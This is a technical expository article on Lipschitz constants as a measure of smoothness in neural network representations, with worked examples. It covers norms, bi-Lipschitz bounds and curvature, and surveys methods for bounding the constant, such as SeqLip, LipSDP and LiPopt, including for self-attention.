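# Lipschitz constants as a measure of smoothness in learned representations, and what they say about robustness, generalisation and fairness

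## What does a Lipschitz constant say about a learned representation?

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. It is the smallest number $L$ such that the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the network can, say, label photographs correctly. If the network's Lipschitz constant is small, a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. Researchers have therefore often taken a small constant as a sign that a model is robust, that it will do well on new data, and that its internal representation of the inputs is smooth.

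### Layers, representations and manifolds

Networks consist of layers. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, writes a network as a chain of maps,

$$f = f_n \circ f_{n-1} \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad f_i(x) = \sigma(W_i x + b_i),$$

where the map furthest to the right acts first. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector $b_i$, and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero.

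An input's representation at layer $k$ is the vector of its activations at that layer. The layers up to $k$ form the encoder, and the layers after it, which turn the representation into an answer, form the head. The vectors are large. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023), the image classifier ResNet50 takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class. The version of the language model BERT that Jukić uses has 12 layers, and at each of them a word or piece of a word is a vector of 768 numbers.

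Real data occupy very little of such a space. If you photograph a cup on a turntable from every side, the pictures form a closed curve in a space of 150,528 dimensions, because the angle alone determines each picture. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data in general lie on or near a curved surface (a manifold) of far lower dimension than the space around it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the hypothesis is still debated, and that image data in particular may lie on several disconnected surfaces, one for each class. An encoder maps the data surface to another set of points, called the representation manifold.

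There is good evidence that such surfaces exist inside language models and affect what the models do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved arrangements for concepts such as days of the week, colours and temperatures. In its experiments, pushing a model's activations along one of these curves changed the model's answers (the name of a colour, a description of a temperature) gradually and predictably. It therefore makes sense to ask how smooth a representation manifold is, and the Lipschitz constant is one possible measure.

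### The definition, and the region it covers

In symbols, the constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

Here "sup" means the supremum, which is the largest ratio if there is one and otherwise the value that the ratios approach from below. The function $3x$ has constant 3, and sine and ReLU both have constant 1. Earlier papers also gave 1 for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects these values to 1/4 for sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax.

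Because the constant is a supremum, it describes the worst pair of inputs, however atypical that pair is. A function that is flat except for one ramp of height 1 and width 0.001 has a constant of 1,000. The choice of which inputs to include therefore matters a great deal.

The global constant covers every possible input, the local constant covers a small region, usually a ball around one data point, and the effective constant covers the region where real data lie. These can differ greatly, even for a function as simple as $x^2$. It has no finite global constant, because it gets steeper without end. Its local constant is 2 within distance 1 of the point 0, and 202 within distance 1 of the point 100. If all the real data lie between 0 and 1, the effective constant is 2, and the steepness at 100 does not matter in use.

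Nearly all language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called self-attention. It mixes the vectors of different words using weights computed from those same vectors, so the input is multiplied by functions of itself, much as in $x^2$. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant within any ball but in general no finite global one, because its sensitivity can grow with the size of the input and the length of the text. A Lipschitz constant for a transformer is therefore meaningful only for a specified region of inputs.

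Schulte and Rügamer prove that a map with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, however large, cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the dimension of the surface on which they lie. A curve may bend, shrink or fold as it passes through the layers, but it cannot become a two-dimensional sheet. Most studies that estimate this dimension layer by layer find that it rises in the early layers and falls later, and Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the usual estimators do not track the true dimension. Because the theorem holds for any finite $L$, it does not show whether one network is better than another.

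### The choice of distance

The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance, so Luo and colleagues write $K_{p \to q}$ for a bound that uses the $p$-norm on inputs and the $q$-norm on outputs. A norm measures the length of a vector. The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the $\infty$-norm is the largest absolute value.

The choice of norm can change the constant by orders of magnitude. For the function that adds up the 150,528 numbers of an image, the constant is 1 with the 1-norm on inputs and $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, with the 2-norm. With the $\infty$-norm it is 150,528, because every entry can rise by one unit at the same time. Units also matter, because measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the same classifier's constant 255 times smaller. Two published constants are comparable only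 if they use the same distances. From here on, distances are Euclidean for both inputs and outputs unless stated otherwise.

Euclidean distance is a questionable guide to which inputs are alike. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes almost every pixel, though a person would barely notice. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises this as a general difficulty for methods that constrain the Lipschitz constant, because they must choose a distance in advance and a suitable one is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (2022) develops one alternative, which is to measure input distance along the data manifold.

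How to measure distance between outputs is also a choice. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths, encodes the shortest paths along a representation manifold, under certain assumptions about how the model forms the manifold. If so, Euclidean distance between representations is not obviously the natural quantity to bound in a language model.

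### Why the largest slope gives the constant

Comparing all pairs of inputs is hopeless in practice, so researchers usually work with slopes. The slope of a function with many inputs and outputs is its Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input at the point $x$. For ResNet50 it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Very close to $x$ the network acts like multiplication by this matrix, plus a fixed vector. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. (The singular values of a matrix are its stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.) For a differentiable function on an open convex domain,

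$$L = \sup_{x} \|J_f(x)\|_2.$$

One half of this is nearly immediate. Take a tiny step from $x$ in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. The output moves by about $\|J_f(x)\|_2$ times the length of the step, so $L$ cannot be smaller than that. For the other half, walk from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line and add up the changes on the way:

$$f(y)-f(x) = \int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

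At each point of the walk from $x$ to $y$, the Jacobian stretches the step by at most the largest spectral norm, so the total change is at most that norm times $\|x-y\|$. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Luo and colleagues handle these with the Clarke subdifferential, a generalised gradient that includes the slopes near a kink and every average of them.

The straight-line argument requires a convex domain, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Without that condition the identity can fail badly. Suppose a function equals 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, equals 1 on the interval from 1.01 to 2, and is undefined in between. Its slope is zero at every point, but its Lipschitz constant is 100, because the inputs 1 and 1.01 are 0.01 apart and their outputs are 1 apart.

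Khromov and Singh state the identity without the convexity condition, but the condition matters for their effective constant, which they define as the largest Jacobian norm over the data and their neighbourhood. If image classes lie on disconnected surfaces, as some of the evidence suggests, that region can have gaps. A classifier's output could then be almost constant around each photograph of a cat or a dog and change only in the gap between the two classes. The largest Jacobian norm over the region would be small, even if the ratio of output change to input distance between a cat and a dog were large.

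### Chains of layers

The constant of a chain is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The proof takes one line. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x-y\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W_i$ is the spectral norm of $W_i$. Adding a bias $b_i$ does not change this constant, because the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted. A network with ReLU activations therefore has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

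The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant. Suppose one layer stretches the horizontal direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the vertical direction to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every point where it was, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most, so it tends to be far too large for deep networks.

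We can infer little about the full network's smoothness from the encoder's constant alone, because the head may stretch distances that the encoder shrank. If the encoder has constant 0.1 and the head has constant 1,000, then under the rule, the full network's constant can be as high as 100.

### Rescaling

Multiplying every representation by 10 also multiplies the distances between them, and therefore the encoder's Lipschitz constant, by 10. This loses no information, because dividing by 10 recovers the original vectors. If we also divide the head's first weight matrix by 10, the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

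In a ReLU network, this change only requires rescaling existing weights and biases. ReLU applied to $10z$ is ten times ReLU applied to $z$, so one can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. Other positive factors work the same way, so an encoder with a nonzero Lipschitz constant can be given any positive constant without changing the network's predictions. Ranking two models by their encoders' constants is therefore meaningless unless their representations are on a common scale. Final scores have the same scaling problem, which is why proofs of robustness compare the constant with the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

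Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, encountered this when designing a training penalty. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses data into a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the data from the code. They wanted codes of distant data points to stay apart, so they penalised any pair of distant points whose codes were too close relative to the original distance. An encoder could bring this penalty to zero by multiplying all its codes by a large enough number. To prevent this, they added a penalty on pairs whose distance grows, which pushes the encoder towards a constant of at most 1 and so limits the scale of the codes.

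### Collapse, and the demand for a lower bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how far apart an encoder's outputs can be for a given distance between inputs, but not how close together they can be. An encoder that sends every input to the same point has constant 0, the lowest possible, but is useless. Khromov and Singh make the same point about constants close to zero across the whole input space. A less extreme example is the map that takes $(x_1, x_2)$ to $x_1$, which has constant 1, the same as the identity map, even though it discards $x_2$.

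For this reason some researchers ask for a bound from below as well. A map is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive numbers $\ell$ and $L$ with

$$\ell\,\|x-y\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\le\; L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Many papers use a single number $\kappa \ge 1$, with $\ell = 1/\kappa$ and $L = \kappa$. The advantage of using two numbers is that their ratio $L/\ell$ stays the same when all representations are multiplied by 10. The same rescaling raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 10 for a map that originally preserved every distance.

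The demand has been strongest in work on recognising unfamiliar inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that if the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one, the head cannot tell them apart, and the model will be confident when it should be uncertain. This merging is usually called feature collapse.

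*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further and argues that a small upper constant itself causes collapse. It relies on a theorem that, for random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, a function's outputs cluster more tightly around their mean when its constant is smaller. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't seem enough to show collapse. Dividing all outputs by 10 makes them cluster ten times as tightly without merging any. The harm comes from some pairs losing distance relative to others, which the upper constant doesn't measure.

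Zhan and colleagues show collapse in a small experiment. They took 20 points from a V-shaped curve, with one class on each arm, and trained ordinary autoencoders to compress the curve to one dimension. With hidden layers of width 2, 16 or 256, the encoder gave points from different arms overlapping codes. To reconstruct the points, the decoder then had to vary very sharply within the overlap. An encoder that varies slowly can therefore require a steep map after it. When they added their penalties, the codes of the two classes no longer overlapped at widths 16 and 256.

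They also state the bi-Lipschitz condition in terms of slopes. If the map is smooth with a smooth inverse, and distances on both sides are measured along the surfaces, then it is bi-Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$ exactly when all singular values of its Jacobian, restricted to directions along the data manifold, lie between $1/\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The map must have an inverse because slopes at individual points can't show whether two separate points are sent to the same place. For example, the map from each number $t$ between 0 and $4\pi$ to the point $(\cos t, \sin t)$ has a slope of length 1 everywhere, so it meets the singular value condition with $\kappa = 1$. But the path goes round the circle twice, so $t$ and $t+2\pi$ land on the same point.

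Often, no positive lower bound holds over the whole input space. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network which reduces the number of dimensions cannot be bi-Lipschitz there. For example, a matrix from three dimensions to two must send some direction to zero. A lower bound is easier to get along a low-dimensional data manifold. Zhan and colleagues find that for a manifold of dimension $m$, a number of output dimensions proportional to $m$ is enough for the bi-Lipschitz condition. Preserving all distances along the manifold exactly may need a number that grows with $m^2$, which they put at over 50 for a manifold of dimension 10.

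Some architectures provide a lower bound by construction. A residual layer computes $x + h(x)$. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $\alpha < 1$, the layer can shorten or lengthen the distance between two points by at most a fraction $\alpha$, so it is bi-Lipschitz with bounds $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) extends the argument to a stack of such layers, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten layers with $\alpha = 0.5$, the bounds are about 0.001 and 58.

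A lower bound is also not always desirable. A classifier that should ignore lighting has to give photographs that differ only in lighting the same representation, which a strict lower bound over all images would forbid. Collapse is a fault only when the merged inputs differ in a way that matters for the task, and this can't be determined from any distance between pixels.

### Curvature

Take a positive number $k$ and the map that sends each real number $t$ to the point

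$$\left(\frac{\cos kt}{k},\; \frac{\sin kt}{k}\right).$$

Its derivative is $(-\sin kt, \cos kt)$, which has length 1 for all $t$ and $k$, so by the Jacobian identity the map has Lipschitz constant 1 for every $k$. Its image is a circle of radius $1/k$. A circle's curvature is one divided by its radius, so this circle has curvature $k$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 1,000 therefore multiplies the curvature by a thousand but leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

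A bi-Lipschitz condition does not limit curvature. The map $t \mapsto (t, \sin(kt)/k)$ bends a straight line into a wave. Two outputs are at least as far apart as their inputs, because the first coordinate is $t$ itself, and at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart, because the derivative's length never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. These bounds hold for every $k$, but the curvature at each crest is $k$, so it can be arbitrarily large.

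Rippled curves like this occur in working models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. Replacing the activity in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

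The curvature is useful because a straight line would crowd 150 counts into one dimension, where neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. A separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that ripples are the best way to make this compromise. The model does the task well with this representation, even though it would count as a poor one if "smooth" meant "nearly flat".

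A Lipschitz constant limits how much a map stretches distances. Jukić distinguishes this property, Lipschitz continuity, from "Lipschitz smoothness", which limits how fast the slope changes and so concerns second derivatives. The two are independent. The function $\sin(kx)/k$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches $k$, while $1{,}000x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and a second derivative of zero. Jukić also uses Besov smoothness, which measures how irregular a function is at finer and finer scales and can vary from layer to layer. Limited stretching is one legitimate sense in which a representation manifold can be smooth, but a manifold can satisfy it and still be tightly curled, or have lost most of what distinguished one input from another.

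## How is the constant bounded from above?

To guarantee that a network's output moves by at most a certain amount, we need an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. We compute this bound from the network's weights, because testing many pairs of inputs may miss the pair whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs. The fastest methods take seconds but can give bounds that are thousands of times too large, and tighter bounds need much more time and memory.

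### Why exact computation is hard

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, $f(x) = M_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1 x)$. At almost every input, each hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Write $\sigma_i$ for the slope of unit $i$. The list $\sigma$ of all these slopes is the activation pattern, and the Jacobian is

$$J = M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of $J$ over all patterns that some input produces. With 20 hidden units there are up to about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. With 300 units there can be about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

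Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks (two layers of weights, one of hidden units). If an algorithm could always do this in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Their proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network. Choose $n$ independent vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each with $n$ entries. Let them be the columns of $M_1$, and let $M_2$ be a single row of ones. The Jacobian is then the row $(h_1\cdot\sigma, \dots, h_n\cdot\sigma)$, and its squared length is

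$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot \sigma)^2.$$

Because the vectors are independent, each possible pattern has an input that produces it. Finding the network's constant therefore means maximising this sum over all lists of zeros and ones. This amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Luo and colleagues cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis (2020) that also rules out efficient approximation under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. These are worst-case results, and small networks can still be manageable. Jordan and Dimakis also built LipMIP, which uses integer programming to compute exact constants of ReLU networks for the 1-norm and $\infty$-norm.

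### The product of spectral norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It requires only the weight matrices, and the main work is finding each matrix's largest singular value $\sigma_1$. The standard method is power iteration, which Luo and colleagues describe for a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

1. Start with a random vector $u$ of length 1.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
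3. Compute $Wv$ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new $u$.
4. Take $u^\top W v$ as the estimate of $\sigma_1$, and return to step 2 until it settles.

Each round strengthens the direction that $W$ stretches most, relative to all other directions. For example, suppose $W$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and $u$ starts halfway between the two axes. The first three estimates are 2.864, 2.998 and 2.99998, and the true value is 3. After $T$ rounds the error is at most of order $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_2$ is the second-largest singular value. A round takes two multiplications of a matrix by a vector, about $2m^2$ operations for an $m \times m$ matrix, while an exact calculation takes on the order of $m^3$. The estimate approaches $\sigma_1$ from below, so stopping too early gives a product slightly smaller than the guaranteed bound.

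Convolutional layers, which image classifiers use, slide a small grid of weights across the image. This is a linear operation, so it has a matrix, but the matrix can be enormous. A layer with 150,528 inputs and as many outputs would have a matrix with about 23 billion entries, most of them zero. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out. For a layer $f(x) = Mx + b$, they define

$$g(x) = \tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2 = \tfrac12\|Mx\|^2.$$

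The gradient of $g$ is $M^\top M x$, the vector that one round of power iteration computes before rescaling. Deep learning software computes gradients automatically, so the method works for any layer of this form without constructing its matrix.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be computed for networks of almost any size, but it is often too large to be useful. For AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in image recognition, Scaman and Virmaux obtained $3.62 \times 10^7$. Under this bound, an input change of length 0.001 could move the outputs by as much as 36,200.

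### The absolute value, worked by hand

We can see where the product goes wrong in a network with two hidden units:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first weight matrix is the column $(1,-1)^\top$ and the second is the row $(1,1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. The true Lipschitz constant of $|x|$ is 1.

A slope of 2 would require both units to rise at full rate as $x$ moves, which never happens. When $x$ is positive only the first unit is on, and when $x$ is negative only the second is. Tracking the activation pattern $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ gives

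$$J = (1\;\;1)\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_1 & 0\\ 0 & \sigma_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \sigma_1 - \sigma_2.$$

The patterns that occur are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with slopes 1 and −1, so the constant is 1. We don't need to know which patterns occur here, because the largest $|\sigma_1 - \sigma_2|$ would still be 1 if $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ could take any values between 0 and 1.

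We aren't always so lucky. Change one sign and the network becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x,$$

which also has constant 1. Its slope is now $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$. If we let both values vary freely, the maximum is 2, at the pattern $(1,1)$. No input produces that pattern, but it would occur if both units had a bias of 1, because both would then be on for $x$ between −1 and 1. A method that uses only the weights and not the biases can't tell these two networks apart, so the best bound it can give for the function $x$ is 2.

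### AutoLip and SeqLip

Many networks have branches, such as the skip connections in residual networks, so a plain product over layers does not apply to them. Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm AutoLip takes any function that software can differentiate, together with the list of operations that compute it. It goes through the operations in order and gives each a bound. For each input to an operation, it multiplies the bound on that input by the largest slope of the operation with respect to it, and then adds up the results:

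$$L_k = \sum_{i<k} \max\|\partial_i g_k\|\; L_i.$$

AutoLip computes its bound in one pass through the network, plus a power iteration for each linear layer. For a simple chain of layers with ReLU activations, this bound equals the product of the layers' spectral norms, so AutoLip extends the product bound to more architectures without tightening it.

SeqLip, from the same paper, does tighten the bound, but only for chains of layers. It replaces the unknown activation patterns with free values between 0 and 1, as we did for $|x|$. Maximising over all layers at once would be too hard, so SeqLip splits the network into pairs of neighbouring weight matrices, maximises over the activations between each pair, and multiplies the results. The $|x|$ network has only one pair, and SeqLip returns 1.

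SeqLip gives a tighter bound than the product because the direction one layer stretches most rarely matches the direction the next layer stretches most. Activations can only shrink individual coordinates, which limits how well they can align those directions. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if the directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value, every activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its bound would fall by a factor of about $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

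SeqLip tightens the bound less for trained networks. For a ten-layer network with two inputs and 20 units per layer, it lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463. Because the network has only two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux could also search a fine grid for the steepest point, and the largest slope they found was 17.1. On AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the bound by a factor of between six and seven, to $5.45 \times 10^6$.

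SeqLip's result for a large network isn't a guaranteed upper bound. Trying every pattern is practical only up to about 20 units per layer. Beyond that, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which gives a number that is too small if it misses the maximum. For the largest layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. The greedy search came within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check it, but they couldn't check it on networks such as AlexNet.

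### LipSDP: constraints on slopes

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain guaranteed bounds without searching over patterns. They use the fact that ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $d$ and its output by $a$, then

$$a(d-a) \ge 0.$$

The $|x|$ network shows how this leads to a bound. Let $x$ change by $d$, and let the outputs of the two units change by $a$ and $b$. The second unit's input changes by $-d$, so we know that $a(d-a) \ge 0$ and $b(-d-b) \ge 0$. The network's output changes by $a+b$. Adding twice each of the two non-negative quantities to $(a+b)^2$ can only make it larger, so

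$$(a+b)^2 \;\le\; (a+b)^2 + 2a(d-a) + 2b(-d-b) \;=\; d^2 - (a-b-d)^2 \;\le\; d^2.$$

The output therefore never changes by more than the input, which proves that the constant is at most 1.

The only clever step was choosing to add each constraint twice. LipSDP automates this choice by searching for non-negative multipliers, one for each unit, that prove the smallest possible bound. The leftover expression must never be positive, which can be written as a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. The search then becomes a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. LipSDP takes the weights and the limits on the activation's slope as inputs and returns an upper bound on the global constant.

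Fazlyab and colleagues offer three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer saves time by using one per layer. LipSDP-Network, which they describe as the most accurate, adds constraints on pairs of units. However, these pairwise constraints are false in general. For two units with the same activation function, they require the difference between the output changes to lie between zero and the difference between the input changes. Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −3 to −1. The output changes are 1 and 0, a difference of 1, but the input changes are 1 and 2, a difference of −1. Results from LipSDP-Network are therefore not guaranteed upper bounds. The other two versions aren't affected because they don't use these constraints.

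LipSDP-Neuron's running time grows quickly with width. On a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory, it took about 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. The largest network Fazlyab and colleagues tested had 50,000 hidden units in 500 layers and took about 12 minutes. To handle it, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

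They report that LipSDP's bounds for classifiers of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, almost coincide with the true constant, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They compare the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. For the network that computes $x$, this norm is 2 although the true constant is 1. LipSDP's result can't be smaller than this norm, because LipSDP doesn't use biases and some choice of biases would switch every unit on at once. The close match therefore shows that LipSDP is near the best possible bound for a method that ignores biases, but the true constants could still be smaller.

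### LiPopt: polynomial certificates

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, write the slope of a single-output network as a polynomial in the activation slopes and the direction in which the input moves. If $\lambda$ minus this polynomial is never negative, $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Their method, LiPopt, proves such a bound by writing the difference as a sum of terms that obviously can't be negative.

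LiPopt assumes differentiable activations, which formally excludes ReLU, but the polynomial for $|x|$ shows the idea. It is $t(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)$, where $t$ is between −1 and 1 and gives the direction of movement. With $r = (t+1)/2$, so that $r$ is between 0 and 1,

$$1 - t(\sigma_1-\sigma_2) = r(1-\sigma_1) + r\sigma_2 + (1-r)\sigma_1 + (1-r)(1-\sigma_2).$$

Each factor on the right is between 0 and 1, so the sum can't be negative and 1 is an upper bound. For a larger network, a linear program searches for a decomposition of this kind with the smallest $\lambda$. Allowing products of more factors makes the bound tighter but greatly increases the number of possible terms. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 1.5 million terms with up to two factors, and 930 million with up to three.

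Latorre and colleagues reduce this number by leaving out products of variables that the network's connections don't link. The method therefore works best on sparse networks. Their largest trained example was an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 95% of its weights removed. For the output that scores the digit 8, LiPopt gave an upper bound of 88.3, while the product of layer constants was 691.5. The steepest slope at 50,000 random points was 84.2, so LiPopt's bound was at most 5% too large.

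These numbers use the $\infty$-norm on inputs and can't be compared with the Euclidean constants above. Converting a Euclidean bound to the $\infty$-norm multiplies it by the square root of the input dimension, which is 28 for an MNIST image, so LipSDP isn't competitive for that norm. LiPopt can also use tighter limits on the activation slopes when inputs stay within a small region, which gives a local bound.

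### Working through the network one layer at a time

LipSDP puts the whole network into one large matrix condition. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, replace this with a small condition for each layer by treating the layers as successive time steps of a changing system. Extra matrices link each layer's condition to the next. They prove that for fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, the bound is the same as LipSDP's.

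The extra matrices in GLipSDP add variables, which made it slower than LipSDP for fully connected networks of up to eight layers. It was faster for deeper ones. Grouping layers can also reduce computation time. For a 32-layer network with 32 units per layer, eight groups of four layers took the least time.

GLipSDP also handles convolutions without turning them into huge matrices, and it covers pooling and residual layers. On an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, trained on MNIST, it gave a bound of 13.644, compared with a product bound of 25.973. The steepest slope that Pauli and colleagues found by testing inputs was 13.32, so GLipSDP's bound was within 2.5% of the true constant. But the method ran out of memory on a laptop with 32 GB when applied to a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, which is small by current standards. Pauli and colleagues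 had to split that network and multiply the bounds of its parts.

All the bounds so far, apart from LiPopt's local version, cover every possible input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the constant within a ball around one input and make use of the biases. Their algorithm takes the weights, the biases, the activation function, and the centre and radius of the ball. At each hidden layer it does the following:

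1. It bounds how fast each unit's input can change as the network's input moves within the ball.
2. It runs the centre of the ball through the network to get each unit's value there. Adding and subtracting the radius times the bound from step 1 gives a range that the unit's input can't leave.
3. It uses this range to narrow the limits on the unit's slope. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive has slope exactly 1, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0.
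4. It chooses the multipliers for the layer and computes a matrix that passes the accumulated information on to the next layer.

Local information helps only when the ball is small enough to determine which units are on. In the earlier network that computes $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a ball of radius 1 around $x=5$ keeps the first unit's input between 4 and 6 and the second's between −6 and −4. The slopes must therefore be 1 and 0, and the bound is exactly 1. In a ball of radius 1 around 0, both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the algorithm can't fix either slope and the bound goes back to 2.

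The algorithm has three versions, which differ in step 4. The most accurate solves a small semidefinite program with one multiplier per unit, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the program with a formula. The computation each requires grows linearly with the number of layers, and Xu and Sivaranjani prove that all three give true upper bounds. They tested the algorithm on MNIST classifiers and on random networks, the smaller of which had only five inputs and 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over earlier semidefinite methods, and bounds that approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrinks. The algorithm covers standard feedforward networks, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers.

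### Self-attention

Standard self-attention, as noted earlier, has no finite global constant to bound, a result that Luo and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues (2021). A small example shows why. Let each word be a single number and set all the weights to 1. Attention replaces the first word's number with a weighted average of all the numbers, in which the weight of word $j$ is proportional to $e^{x_1 x_j}$:

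$$y_1 = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}}.$$

Take three words with the values $0$, $s$ and $-s$. The first word gives all three equal weight, so $y_1 = 0$. If $x_1$ increases slightly, weight moves from $-s$ towards $s$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1+2s^2}{3}.$$

This slope is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, and it has no upper limit. When the other two values are larger, the weights shift more sharply and the values being averaged are further apart. These two effects multiply, so the slope grows with the square of $s$.

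Luo and colleagues collect three formulas that give upper bounds on the slope for inputs within a ball. In this example, the spectral norm of the whole Jacobian is about 67 at $s=10$. A formula by Hu and colleagues (2024) gives a bound of at least 4,800 for any ball around this input, and the bound grows with the square of the number of words. A formula by Castin and colleagues (2024) gives about 1,250 for the smallest ball around zero that contains the input, and this bound grows only with the square root of the number of words.

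The most recent formula, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), gives about 134, only twice the true value. It is tighter because it uses the attention weights at the input. If one word receives nearly all the attention, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the bound is lower. But the weights change with the input, so a guarantee for a whole ball of inputs would need the formula's largest value in that ball.

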